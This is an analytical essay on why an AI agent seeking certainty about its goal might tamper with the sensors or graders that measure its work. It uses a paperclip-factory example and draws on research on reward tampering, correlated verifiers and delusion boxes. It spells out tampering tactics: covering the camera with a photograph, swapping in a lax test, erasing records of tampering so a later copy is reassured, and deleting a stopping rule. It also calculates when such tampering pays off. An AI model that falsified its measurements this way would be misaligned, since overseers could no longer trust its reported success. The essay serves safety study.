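# How an agent's search for certainty that its goal is met can lead to measurement tampering

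## Outcomes, readings and the doubt that remains

Measurement tampering is when an AI system interferes with the sensors, tests or people that judge its work, so that they register success whether or not the work succeeded. The usual explanation is that a system rewarded for good measurements during training may learn to produce good measurements. Another explanation is that an agent (any system that picks actions for their expected effect on a goal) can never be completely sure that it has met its goal, even when the goal is small and the agent has met it. So it may keep checking. Because it checks through instruments, it might end up making sure that the instruments show success instead of making sure that the goal is met.

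In a simple example, a machine runs a factory, and its one task is to make exactly one million paperclips that meet a specification. A camera over the conveyor belt counts them. The *outcome* is the state of the world that the task calls for, here a million good paperclips in the bins. The *reading* is whatever an instrument shows about the outcome, here the number on the camera's counter. The machine's *credence* is the probability it assigns to a claim, here that the bins hold a million good paperclips.

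Suppose the counter stands at 1,000,000 and the agent's credence that the outcome holds is 0.999. The remaining 0.001 is its *residual doubt*. One clip may have gone under the camera twice, or a bent one may have looked straight from above. A *check* is any act that produces a new reading, or examines an old one, to learn whether the outcome holds. Running the clips past the camera again is a check, and so is inspecting the counter's memory. Some errors remain after these checks. If a scratch on the lens registers as a clip, every recount will include it. A defect that makes each repetition wrong in the same way is a *shared fault*.

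In software, the equivalent of the camera is usually a *grader*, the program, model or person that decides whether the agent's work counts as a success.

### Tampering, and luck with a bad instrument

A *false pass* is a reading that shows success when the outcome does not hold, whatever the cause. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built test data around this case in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each example has one true label for the outcome and several yes-or-no measurements of it. When all the measurements are positive, they call the example a "real positive" if the label is also positive and a "fake positive" if it is negative.

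Their simplest dataset consists of short Python programs about a diamond in a vault. Three measurements test for the diamond: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, a "protector" routine puts a hard rock in the vault, replaces the shine function with one that always returns the diamond's value, and rewrites the printed description. A "robber" routine then takes the diamond, but all three measurements still pass.

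*Measurement tampering* means changing how a reading depends on the outcome, so that the reading shows success whatever the outcome. Roger and colleagues describe an AI system that subverts several measurements at once to make the result look good, but the term also applies to a single camera. If the factory agent tapes a photograph of a full bin in front of the lens, it has tampered, because the counter would show a million even if the bins were empty.

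Measurement tampering overlaps with *reward tampering*. Many agents learn by reinforcement, which means they act to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) identify two parts of the reward process that an agent might interfere with. The first is the reward function, typically a program on a nearby computer, which the agent could rewrite or influence through its updates. The second is the information that this program receives about the world. If the factory gives its agent one unit of reward whenever the counter shows a million, the taped photograph is tampering of the second kind. Without that reward, it is still measurement tampering but not reward tampering.

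Neither term covers an agent that benefits from a false pass that was already possible. For example, the lens might fog up in humid weather and the camera count some clips twice, so that the counter reaches a million when the bins hold 990,000. An agent that stops there passes the test without completing its task, but it hasn't interfered with anything. Even if it knows about the fog and chooses a humid day to run the belt, it is exploiting an existing fault, and Everitt and colleagues exclude such "gaming" of a reward function from their definition.

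The boundary of what counts as tampering is not entirely sharp. Roger and colleagues count putting a hard rock in the vault as tampering, even though the hardness sensor still works exactly as built. A workable test is whether the agent's own action made the reading pass when the goal was not met and the reading would otherwise have failed. The rock meets that test, but stopping because a fogged camera indicates success does not, since the agent did nothing to change the camera's reading.

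### Why a small goal might not stay small

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made the checking argument in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*. His agent's final goal is to make 32 paperclips, and it maximises expected utility. This means it scores each action's possible results, weights the scores by their probabilities, and takes the action with the highest total. After making the clips, it can use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and to fix any that don't. It can then run more batches of tests, each of which adds much less expected utility than the last. But the agent keeps testing, and acquiring resources for more tests, as long as no other action has higher expected utility.

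Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that capping an agent's goal does not make it safe. A machine told to make *at least* a million paperclips will keep making them in case it has miscounted. If it is told to make *exactly* a million, it will avoid making extras but keep counting and inspecting the clips, and eventually build computers to look for obscure ways it might have failed, such as having false memories of the whole production run. A target range does not help either, because the agent still cannot be certain that its total falls within the range.

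An agent that updates its credence by Bayes' rule multiplies its odds of success by a factor for each new piece of evidence. At a credence of 0.999, the odds are 999 to 1. A passing reading that is twice as likely when the outcome holds as when it does not raises them to 1,998 to 1, and the next such reading, if it is independent, raises them to 3,996 to 1. A credence of exactly 1 would require infinite odds, which no finite number of doublings can produce.

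That alone gives the agent no reason to do anything. The reason comes from what it can do about a failure. Let success be worth 1 and failure 0, and let the agent have a check that finds half of all the failures there might be, together with a repair that fixes whatever the check finds. Before the check, the probability of success is 0.999. Afterwards it is 0.9995. The check with repair is therefore worth 0.0005, and the agent takes it whenever it costs less than that. A second check of the same power halves the doubt again and is worth 0.00025. In general the *n*th check is worth

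0.001 / 2ⁿ

which is always more than zero. If checking is free, the agent never reaches a check that it should refuse.

Certainty itself has no value to an agent that cares only about the paperclips, so a check is useful to it only if it can fix a failure the check reveals. If it can't repair anything, a check might raise its credence to about 0.9995 or uncover a failure and lower it to zero, but the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still the original 0.999. Bostrom notes in another footnote that, in the standard models, information that will never affect any of your decisions is worth nothing to you. The 32-paperclip argument therefore depends on his brief mention of corrective action.

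### What it would take to stop

Most of the replies to Bostrom dispute the assumption that the agent loses nothing by checking. The 2012 footnote concedes the point, since it describes what the agent could do if checking had no relevant downside. The figures above can be used to work out how much this concession matters. Suppose each check loses the agent a fixed amount of value, where success is worth 1. If the loss is 0.0001, the agent runs three checks and stops, because the fourth would add only 0.0000625. At one millionth it runs nine, and at one billionth nineteen. Making the loss a hundred thousand times smaller therefore adds only sixteen checks. All the possible checks together can add at most 0.001, so the agent will never give up more than a thousandth of the value of success to run them.

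These numbers are small, and they apply to an agent that pays for its electricity and has other work to do. We can't assume they hold for Bostrom's agent, because using resources deters it only if doing so lowers its own utility. If its utility function counts only paperclips, using a galaxy's worth of computers lowers its utility only if the agent has some other paperclip-related use for the galaxy.

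Even an agent this narrow would have to consider the risk that the check itself does damage. If every recount carries a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the batch beyond repair, the agent should stop after nine. Ambitious verification schemes carry more of this risk than modest ones because they give people a reason to intervene. How much more depends on how easily people could stop the agent, so the disagreement is really about how powerful the agent is relative to them.

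Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objects to that part of the picture in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book. He doubts that great intelligence would bring anything close to omnipotence, and adds that nobody should write a program that believes it may use up everything on Earth in pursuit of its goal, whatever that goal is. This is hard to fault as engineering advice, but it assumes that designers can build a resource limit into the agent's goal or enforce one from outside, and that the limit also binds any helpers the agent creates. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a LessWrong post about the 32-paperclip footnote, proposed a penalty on resource use that would also cover such helpers. A limit enforced from outside, such as a fixed allowance of computing time, stops the checking but doesn't change what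 the agent would do with a larger allowance.

Deadlines work in a similar way. *Superintelligence 12*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, points out that long-term investment in infrastructure is less attractive when time horizons are short and goals need few resources. If the task is to have a million paperclips in the bins at six o'clock, then at one minute past six the agent can no longer correct a shortfall and, by the argument about bare checks, has no reason to look for one. This assumes that the goal expires at the deadline. An agent told to deliver the clips "as soon as possible" could deliver them promptly and still spend the rest of time making sure that it had.

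A different proposal changes the agent's decision rule and leaves costs unchanged. A *satisficer* accepts any option that meets a fixed standard, rather than looking for the best one. Its standard could be a *confidence threshold*, the credence or pass probability at which a task counts as done. With a threshold of 0.95, the factory agent should stop at once, since it is already at 0.999.

*A Little Puzzle about Termination* considers the objection that the agent might never be certain its credence had reached the threshold, and so might check its confidence, then its confidence in that confidence, without end. The post replies that the agent can be 95 per cent certain without knowing that it is, and that this is enough to make it stop. The stopping rule fires when the credence crosses the threshold, much as a thermostat switches off at a set temperature without having beliefs about it. That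 seems right, and it removes the regress for any agent whose stopping rule is a plain piece of code.

The commenters raised stronger objections. An agent that could rewrite itself, and otherwise wanted to maximise its chance of success, would have a reason to delete the rule, so the reply works only if the agent cannot change its own code or does not want to. Bostrom has a separate objection, which John Danaher explains in his discussion of the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Nothing guarantees that the agent will reach 95 per cent by a route that people would find sensible. The first plan it considers might be the most extravagant one available, and that plan would also meet the threshold. Danaher says he does not know what to make of this, because it is hard to say how far-fetched a possibility must be before one can ignore it. The objection shows that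 a threshold leaves the choice of plan open, but it gives no reason to expect the extravagant plan, which would usually take more work to find and carry out than running the factory for a day.

Another commenter under the same post thought the discussion had focused on the wrong uncertainty. After a few good pictures of the table, the commenter argued, the agent would mainly be unsure whether the paperclips are what the user meant, rather than whether they are there, and any competent program would ask. But the user's answer would also be a reading that the agent uses to check its success.

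### The two steps of the claim

One comment in that thread explains how checking could lead to tampering. If the designers put the threshold inside the utility function, so that the agent scores a success when its credence passes 0.95, the agent has a reason to raise its credence. It could do so by making good paperclips or by interfering with whatever produces the number. The commenter called this interference wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains.

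The claim that a search for certainty leads to measurement tampering therefore has two steps. In both, saying that an agent "wants" something is shorthand for saying that its way of choosing favours that thing.

1. **From wanting the outcome to wanting certainty about it.** An agent that aims at a million paperclips comes to spend effort on raising its credence that there are a million.
2. **From certainty about the outcome to certainty about the reading.** An agent that spends effort on raising its credence comes to spend it on making sure that the counter shows a million.

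Bostrom's argument supports the first step, to checking, only if the agent can repair what it finds and checking uses little of what the agent values. The argument does not support the second step, to tampering, because an agent that wants the paperclips has good reason to protect the camera. A photograph over the lens adds no clips to the bins and stops the agent from finding out what is missing. Since the agent knows the photograph is there, the counter's reading can no longer make it more confident that the goal is met. The second step requires something that attaches value to the reading itself, such as a reward computed from the counter or a threshold set on the probability of passing, and even then tampering has to be easier than honest work.

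The two steps therefore need separate evidence. A machine that recounts its paperclips a thousand times through a camera it has not tampered with is evidence for the first step but not for the second. A machine that tapes up the photograph before it has counted anything shows that it values the reading, but gives no sign that doubt about the paperclips led it to do so.

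## What repeated checking can and cannot establish

The odds that an agent has met its goal can keep doubling with each reading that indicates success only if the readings are independent. Readings from a single instrument usually aren't, because they share its faults, so the agent's confidence will stop rising long before the agent runs out of time to take more readings.

### One camera, many counts

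Suppose that before any counting the agent has a credence of 0.9 that the bins hold a million good clips. A good batch always passes the count. A bad batch can pass in two ways. With probability 0.01 the camera has a shared fault, and then every count passes. If the camera has no such fault, a bad batch still slips through any one count with probability 0.05, independently each time. The probability that a bad batch passes *n* counts in a row is therefore

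0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05ⁿ

and by Bayes' rule the agent's credence after *n* passes is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05ⁿ))

| Passes so far | Credence that the batch is good | Credence if there were no shared fault | Share of the remaining bad batches that the next count would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| 1 | 99.34% | 99.45% | 79% |
| 2 | 99.86% | 99.97% | 19% |
| 3 | 99.888% | 99.999% | 1% |
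| No limit | 99.889% | 100% | 0% |

The agent starts with odds of 9 to 1. One bad batch in a hundred will pass however often the agent counts, so repeated passes can multiply the odds by at most 100, to 900 to 1. A confidence threshold of 99.99 per cent requires odds of 9,999 to 1. An agent with that threshold and only this camera will never reach it, and will keep counting forever if nothing else makes it stop. An agent that overlooked the shared fault would think it had crossed the threshold after three counts.

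The last column shows why the later counts achieve so little. The first count removes most of the bad batches that a working camera can detect, so those that remain are increasingly the ones counted with a faulty camera. These make up 17 per cent of the remaining bad batches after one count, 80 per cent after two and 99 per cent after three.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general theory for programs that return a language model's answer only if several verification calls all accept it. If *p* is the prior probability of a correct answer and *b* the share of wrong answers that the checker never catches, credence can rise no higher than

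*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

With *p* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.01, this is the camera's 99.889 per cent. Han also shows that repeated checks can establish less than independent checks would even when every error can be caught, as long as some errors are harder to catch than others. In one of the paper's calculations, half of the answers are initially correct, each check accepts 30 per cent of the wrong ones on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, 99.8 per cent of the answers that pass five of them would be correct, but the true figure is 95.3 per cent. After ten checks the true figure is 98.2 per cent, and assuming independence understates the failure rate by a factor of about 3,000.

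Adding a second instrument raises the agent's credence much more than repeating the count. Suppose the agent adds a scale under the bins, with the same error rates as the camera and its own 1 per cent chance of a shared fault, independent of the camera's. The chance that both instruments are faulty is then 1 in 10,000, and the limit on the agent's credence rises to about 99.999 per cent. One pass from each gives a credence of 99.96 per cent, more than any number of counts from the camera alone could give. Two passes from the camera and one from the scale raise it above 99.99 per cent.

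That result depends heavily on the two instruments failing independently. If someone calibrated both against the same wrong sample clip, a fault in one makes a fault in the other likely. If the scale is faulty in half of the cases in which the camera is, the limit falls to 99.94 per cent. The 99.99 per cent threshold is reachable only if the scale works correctly in at least 91 per cent of the cases in which the camera is faulty.

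### When a perfect record is a bad sign

In the table, more passes never lower the agent's credence, because a good batch always passes. Real instruments sometimes reject good work. Suppose a working camera passes a good batch only 95 per cent of the time, while a faulty one still passes everything. The agent's credence peaks at 99.87 per cent after three passes and then declines. It is 93.5 per cent after 100 straight passes and falls towards its starting value of 90 per cent as the run continues. A working camera would pass a good batch 100 times in a row less than 1 per cent of the time, so such a run suggests that the camera is broken, and a broken camera's readings carry no information about the clips.

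Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues analysed this effect in police line-ups in *Too good to be true* (2016). They took from earlier experiments that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time, and estimated that a witness picks out an innocent one 13 per cent of the time. They then assumed that 1 per cent of line-ups are so biased that 90 per cent of witnesses choose the suspect regardless of guilt. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 per cent, and each witness after the third lowers it. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased this way, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

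Their example from cryptography is closer to an agent running tests on its own work. Security software can check whether a large number is prime with the Rabin–Miller test, which wrongly accepts a non-prime at most one time in four. Sixty-four independent repeats should cut the risk to 2⁻¹²⁸, a common security target. But Gunn and colleagues estimate a probability of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ that, within a month, a stray memory error will have changed the test program so that it accepts every non-prime. After twenty-one repeats, the chance of a wrong result from bad luck is already smaller than that, so the other forty-three reduce the total risk very little. Error-correcting memory does help, because it makes the fault that would affect every repeat less likely.

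### Shared faults in real checkers

The 1 per cent in the camera example is an invented figure, and measured overlaps between AI checkers are often much larger. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models judge the same set of about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth by dividing the number of judges by one plus the correlation times the number of other judges. Here that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, so the panel was worth about two independent judges. Because the judges were unanimous on the 51 items they all got wrong, counting their votes could not have revealed those mistakes.

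In *VStress*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated a majority vote of five checks, each wrong 35 per cent of the time, and varied how much their errors overlapped. With independent errors, the vote raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on good and on bad items, from 0.66 to 0.77. The gain shrank as the errors became more alike, and it was zero once all five checks shared every error. They also report that a checker from a different model family added about seven times as much information as another call to the same model. That figure deserves less weight, because the same table lists the checkers from different families as more strongly associated with each other, which is hard to reconcile with their smaller overlap in errors.

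*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that adding a different kind of check works better than repeating the same one. The paper's system judges whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer or phone. On a set of Android tasks chosen to include the hard cases, it inspected files, databases and other structured information about the phone's final state. The best single pass agreed with the official result 79 per cent of the time, and combining three such passes raised this only to 81 per cent. Adding a pass that looked at screenshots and images raised agreement to 87 per cent. Some of that gain came from the extra pass, but with the number of passes held equal, the combination that included a visual pass still reached 84 per cent.

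### Looking does not raise confidence on average

Every credence in the table is for an agent whose checks have all passed. Before the first count, the agent doesn't know whether it will pass. The probability of a pass is 0.906, which is 0.9 from good batches plus about 0.006 from bad batches that pass anyway. If the count passes, the agent's credence rises to 0.9934. If it fails, the credence drops to zero, since a good batch never fails. The probability-weighted average of these two credences is 0.906 × 0.9934 + 0.094 × 0 = 0.9, the same as the agent's credence before the count.

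The same is true of any check. Write *H* for the claim that the outcome holds. Then

P(*H*) = P(*H* | pass) × P(pass) + P(*H* | fail) × P(fail)

The left side is the agent's credence before the check, and the right side is its average credence afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The essay gives the example of witch trials in which accusers took a woman's flight as proof of guilt, but if she stayed, they said that the devil had held her there. Accusers who would have treated either response as proof should have been just as sure of her guilt before they saw what she did.

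So checking alone cannot raise an agent's confidence on average. The agent will probably become more confident, since the count passes nine times in ten, but a failed count lowers its confidence by enough to cancel the average gain from the passes. The average rises only if the agent can also repair bad batches. If it can fix every one that the first count exposes, its probability of ending up with a good batch goes from 0.9 to 0.994.

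The philosopher Bernhard Salow argues in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* that an agent can't knowingly bias an inquiry towards the answer it wants. He counts an inquiry as biased towards a claim if the inquirer expects it, on average, to strengthen their evidence for that claim. For example, someone who wants to believe that their colleagues like them might speak only to the friendliest ones. But because they know they chose the friendliest, they already expect compliments, so only unusually warm ones should encourage them, and lukewarm ones should discourage them.

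Salow sets aside cases in which the inquirer expects to lose relevant information. For example, you could ask a friend to tell you in a year that you are popular, and forget the request by then. Similarly, a factory agent that taped the photograph over the lens and then erased every record of doing so could later look at the counter and be reassured. So could a new copy of the agent that took over the work without being told about the tampering. Wanting to feel certain gives an agent a reason to tamper only if it can arrange to forget, or if it updates its confidence by a cruder method than Bayes' rule.

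### Choosing a test to cross a threshold

The agent's average credence after a test must equal its credence before, but its choice of test can change the chance that its credence reaches a threshold. Suppose that after a bad night in the factory the agent's credence is 0.5, and that the task counts as done once it reaches 0.9. A perfect test takes the credence to 1 half of the time and to 0 the other half, so the credence reaches the threshold with probability 0.5. Suppose the agent instead chooses a laxer test that passes every good batch and one bad batch in nine. The batch passes this test with probability 0.5 + 0.5/9, or 55.6 per cent, and the additional 5.6 percentage points are all false passes. A pass raises the agent's credence to exactly 0.9, so the task counts as done.

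Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, developed the general theory using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The prior probability that a defendant is guilty is 0.3, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can choose which investigation to run but must report whatever it finds. An investigation that always reveals whether the defendant is guilty leads to conviction 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 per cent of the time, even though the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of possible later beliefs "Bayes plausible" if its average equals the prior, and they prove that for every such distribution there is an investigation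 that produces it.

The condition also limits how much the choice of test can raise the agent's chance of crossing its threshold. Whenever the agent crosses a threshold of 0.9, its credence is at least 0.9, and its credence must average 0.5 overall, so it can cross at most 0.5/0.9 of the time, which is the lax test's 55.6 per cent. In general, the highest possible chance of crossing is the prior divided by the threshold. For the original factory agent, with a prior of 0.9 and a threshold of 99.99 per cent, the cap is 90.009 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for a perfect test. With a high threshold, a lenient test therefore offers almost no advantage, provided that whoever applies the threshold knows how lenient the test is. If a supervisor wrongly believes the test is perfect, the cap no longer applies, and a test that passes everything will satisfy the supervisor every time.

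Choosing when to stop has a similar effect to choosing the test. Salow notes that someone who wants their evidence to support a claim to degree 0.9 can keep inquiring and stop as soon as it does. This improves their chance of getting the result they want without biasing the inquiry, because the runs that never reach 0.9 end with lower support, which offsets the gain.

Picking a lax test is measurement tampering if the designers had installed the perfect test and the agent replaced it, because the swap turns readings that would have failed into passes. If the designers left the choice open, the agent altered no existing reading, although it may well have defeated the purpose of testing. In either case, an agent that cared about the clips and could repair a bad batch would prefer the perfect test, because it exposes more bad batches. The lax test appeals only to an agent that values crossing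 the threshold for its own sake.

### When a check is worth making

For an agent that cares about the outcome, a check has value only if some result of it would change what the agent does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with scoring a check by how much it should reduce the expected loss from an action the agent already plans to take. The expected loss of a fixed action is an average over the agent's beliefs, and by the conservation rule the agent cannot expect a check to change that average. The score is therefore never positive, and an agent that checked only when it was above zero would never check anything.

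*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes panels of seven language models that judge proposed solutions, with a separate verification procedure replacing one judge's vote. If the panel splits 6 to 1, changing one vote cannot reverse the majority, so skipping the verification would not change the verdict. On 4 to 3 splits, the same procedure raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

With the factory camera, a failed count proves that the batch is bad, so it would always change what the agent does. If success has a value of 1 and the agent can repair whatever it finds, the value of each count is the probability that it exposes a bad batch. That value is 0.094 for the first count, 0.0052 for the second, 0.00026 for the third and 0.000013 for the fourth, and it falls about twentyfold with each further count. If each count also reduces the agent's total value by one millionth, the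 agent should make four and stop. If counting doesn't reduce the total, Bostrom's agent still has no reason to stop, even though the shared fault means that almost all of its counting accomplishes nothing.

### Acting, checking or declining

Many agents can also decline to act, an option the paperclip story leaves out. Wang and colleagues study a model with three options, and their example is an agent that remembers a customer's address from sixty days ago. The agent should probably just use the address for a parcel of routine documents. It should confirm the address before sending something valuable, and if it can't, it should not send the item.

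Suppose the address has a 0.1 probability of being wrong, and a check gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, whether the address is right or wrong. Declining carries a loss of 1, while acting on a correct address and running checks carry no loss. The check confirms the address with probability 0.82. After a confirmation, the probability that the address is wrong falls to 0.01/0.82, or 1 in 82. If the check contradicts the address, that probability rises to 0.09/0.18, or 1 in 2.

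The agent should act when the probability of error times the loss from a wrong act is below 1, the loss from declining. The check is worthless unless the loss from a wrong act is between 2 and 82, because outside that range the result can't change the agent's decision. If the loss is less than 2, the expected loss from acting is below 1 even after a contradiction, so the agent will act whatever the check shows. If the loss is more than 82, the expected loss from acting exceeds 1 even after a confirmation, so the agent will decline either way.

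| Loss from a wrong act | Best choice without a check | After a confirmation | After a contradiction | Value of the free check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Act | Act | Act | 0 |
| 5 | Act | Act | Decline | 0.27 |
| 10 | Either | Act | Decline | 0.72 |
| 50 | Decline | Act | Decline | 0.32 |
| 100 | Decline | Decline | Decline | 0 |

The check is most valuable at a loss of 10, where the agent would otherwise be undecided. If each check reduced the agent's payoff by 0.1, the range of losses where checking is worthwhile would narrow to between about 3.1 and 72. If each check reduced the payoff by more than 0.72, the agent should never check.

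The agent should stop checking when the stakes are highest because even a confirmation from this particular check is too unreliable to justify a very dangerous action. A perfect check would be worth making however large the possible loss. A *second* independent check also greatly raises the loss at which checking is still worthwhile, since two confirmations in a row reduce the probability of error to 1 in 730. At a loss of 100, one check is worth nothing, but a plan to make two and act only if both confirm is worth 0.63. The stopping rule therefore has to cover sequences of checks, or it will reject the first step of a worthwhile plan. Wang and colleagues found this in practice. At one setting, their system carried out 17 per cent of the safe actions when it looked ahead only one check at a time. When it could plan two checks, it carried out 100 per cent, but it also made many more checks.

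Shared faults bring the upper limit back. With the factory camera, the doubt that remains after unlimited passes is 1 in 901. If shipping a bad batch is more than 901 times as bad as declining to ship, the agent should decline even after a perfect record of counts. Adding the independent scale raises that threshold to about 90,000. The limit on how confident the agent can become with a given set of instruments therefore also limits the stakes at which those instruments can justify acting.

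All these figures depend on the ratio between the loss from a wrong act and the loss from declining. High stakes often raise both, because leaving a valuable parcel in the warehouse also does more harm. If the two losses rise in proportion, the agent's best choice stays the same. If they are equal, the ratio is 1, and the agent should always act without checking, unless it can repair what a check finds. An agent that scores zero both for failing and for admitting that it isn't sure is in that position, and it would have a reason to abstain only if abstaining scored higher than failing.

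Systems that can decline do seem to benefit. Wang and colleagues tested their policy on simulated tool-use tasks, with 500 cases at each of three levels of loss and everything else unchanged. It checked in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8 per cent of the medium ones and 62.8 per cent of the high ones. At the high level it never took a harmful action, while a version that ignored the size of the loss did so in 64.2 per cent of cases. At the medium level, however, both versions took harmful actions in 64.2 per cent of cases. The verifier that Sun and colleagues built for computer tasks can also decline to give a verdict. On Android tasks it decided 82 per cent of the episodes and was right about 95 per cent of those. Its accuracy across all episodes was 90.5 per cent when the researchers counted each abstention as a verdict of failure.

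### What is left at the limit

The agent that has counted its clips many times is 99.889 per cent certain, and more counts will not help it reach its threshold of 99.99 per cent. It could use an instrument with different faults, such as the scale. If the scale's faults really are independent of the camera's, one passing result from the scale, added to the camera's record, would be enough.

It could also improve the clips themselves. Passes from this camera multiply the odds by up to 100, whatever the starting odds, so if better machinery or a careful rebuild raised the prior from 90 per cent to 99.1 per cent, three passes from the same camera would clear the threshold. This would also produce more good batches, which checking without repair does not do.

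The agent's third option is to stop checking and either deliver the batch despite the remaining 1 in 901 doubt, or report that figure to a person and let them decide whether to buy a scale. Stopping can be its best choice only if its goal gives some credit for a batch that is very probably good, or for handing over the decision.

Finally, it could tape the photograph over the lens. That would leave its credence that the clips are good at 99.889 per cent but raise the probability of a pass to 100 per cent. Before any counting, the probability that a batch passes with an untouched camera is 90.6 per cent, and requiring more passes lowers that figure. To raise it to 99.99 per cent without tampering, the agent would have to cut its rate of bad batches from one in ten to about one in 9,400.

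## Formal models of when changing the reading pays

The agent can make a passing reading more likely by taping a photograph over the lens, even though this produces no clips. Suppose that when the agent runs the belt honestly, the batch is good with probability 0.98. The camera passes a good batch with probability 0.99 and never passes a bad one, so honest work produces a passing reading with probability 0.98 × 0.99, or 0.970. The photograph produces a passing reading with probability 0.995, because there is a small chance that it falls off, in which case the camera works as before.

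| Plan | Probability that the clips are good | Probability that the reading passes |
|---|---|---|
| Run the belt | 0.98 | 0.970 |
| Tape up the photograph and make nothing | 0 | 0.995 |
| Run the belt and tape up the photograph | 0.98 | 0.9999 |
| Rebuild the machinery, then run the belt | 0.999 | 0.989 |

If the task counts as done at a pass probability of 0.95, all four plans qualify. At 0.99, only the two plans with the photograph do. Rebuilding the machinery isn't enough to reach 0.99, because honest work can never pass more often than the camera recognises good clips. For any threshold above 0.99, the agent needs a different camera or a false reading. With the rebuilt machinery, a camera that recognised 999 good batches in 1,000 would raise the honest pass rate to 0.998. Installing it would change how the reading depends on the outcome, but it wouldn't be tampering, since the new camera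 would still reject bad batches.

The lower threshold allows honest work but doesn't favour it. If taping up the photograph takes a minute and running the belt takes a day, an agent that picks the easiest qualifying plan will still choose the photograph. An agent that has no threshold and maximises its chance of a pass will do both if running the belt takes no effort. Adding the photograph to honest work raises that chance by 3 percentage points. If people have a 1 per cent chance of noticing the photograph, the penalty would have to be about three times the value of a pass to deter the agent.

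For an agent that values the outcome, only the middle column matters, and the photograph does not raise the figure there at any threshold. If this agent needs a probability of 0.99 that the clips are good, only rebuilding the machinery qualifies. A stricter standard therefore gives it a reason to seek more resources, which may cause other problems, but no reason to falsify the reading.

### Tracing the incentive through a diagram

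The table compares four plans that someone has already thought of. A *causal influence diagram* is more general, because it shows which parts of the world an agent could have a reason to influence. It is a network of nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

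If the factory pays its agent according to the counter, two routes lead from the agent's action to its reward:

action → clips in the bins → counter → reward

action → what covers the lens → counter → reward

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. They use two rules to identify such goals from a diagram. First, an agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. Second, if every path from an observation to the reward passes through one of the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative about something else.

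Suppose the factory could reward its agent for the clips themselves. The counter would then affect the reward only through the agent's own actions, such as when a reading leads it to remake a bad batch, so the agent's only reason to touch the camera would be to see better. This formalizes the point that an agent that wants paperclips has good reason to protect the camera. When the factory bases the reward on the counter instead, the counter affects the reward directly, and the agent can have a reason to change the camera even if it sees no better afterward.

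An arrow means only that one thing *can* affect another. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but showing that one exists requires numbers like those in the table.

Everitt and colleagues' running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. It gains one unit of reward for each diamond in a goal area and loses one for each rock. In the version about false inputs, only four tiles near the agent are visible, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Whenever the agent steps on a certain tile, a fake diamond covers part of the view and stays there as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view of all four tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without moving any real diamonds.

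They call this tampering with the reward function's input, and define it as changing the relationship between the observation and the features that matter to the task beyond the range the designers intended. An agent that turns its head also changes what the camera shows, but within that range. The definition refers to features of the task because a camera with a picture in front of it still accurately shows what is in front of it, but the relationship between its image and the diamonds has changed.

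In the grid, the agent and the reward function share one view, so the fake diamonds also hide the real tiles from the agent. The agent may need to see those tiles, which weakens its incentive to tamper. This deterrent disappears if the agent has its own source of information. For example, a factory agent that can see the belt directly loses no information when it covers the counter's lens.

### The delusion box

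In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) compared four kinds of agent that can fake their own inputs. The agents are idealised, with unlimited computing power. They consider every computable environment that fits what they have observed, weight each by its prior probability, and choose the action with the highest expected future utility. Their observations pass through a *delusion box*, which leaves the observations unchanged until the agent writes a program to alter them.

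The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If *r* is the average reward it expects without the box, it will use the box at the latest when its probability that the box exists exceeds

1 / (2 − *r*)

The higher the honest reward, the surer the agent has to be that the alternative exists. It has to be two thirds sure when the honest reward is 0.5, and about 97 per cent sure when it is 0.97. The agent only needs to replace the reward, so it can leave the rest of the observation unchanged and keep learning about the world.

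The goal-seeking agent earns utility once, when its observations satisfy a goal, and the utility halves with each step of delay. Suppose honest work would certainly succeed in ten steps, while faking the observations would take three. By Ring and Orseau's argument, the agent will use the box once it thinks there is more than a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists. Since honest work is certain to succeed in this example, the agent fakes its observations only because that is faster.

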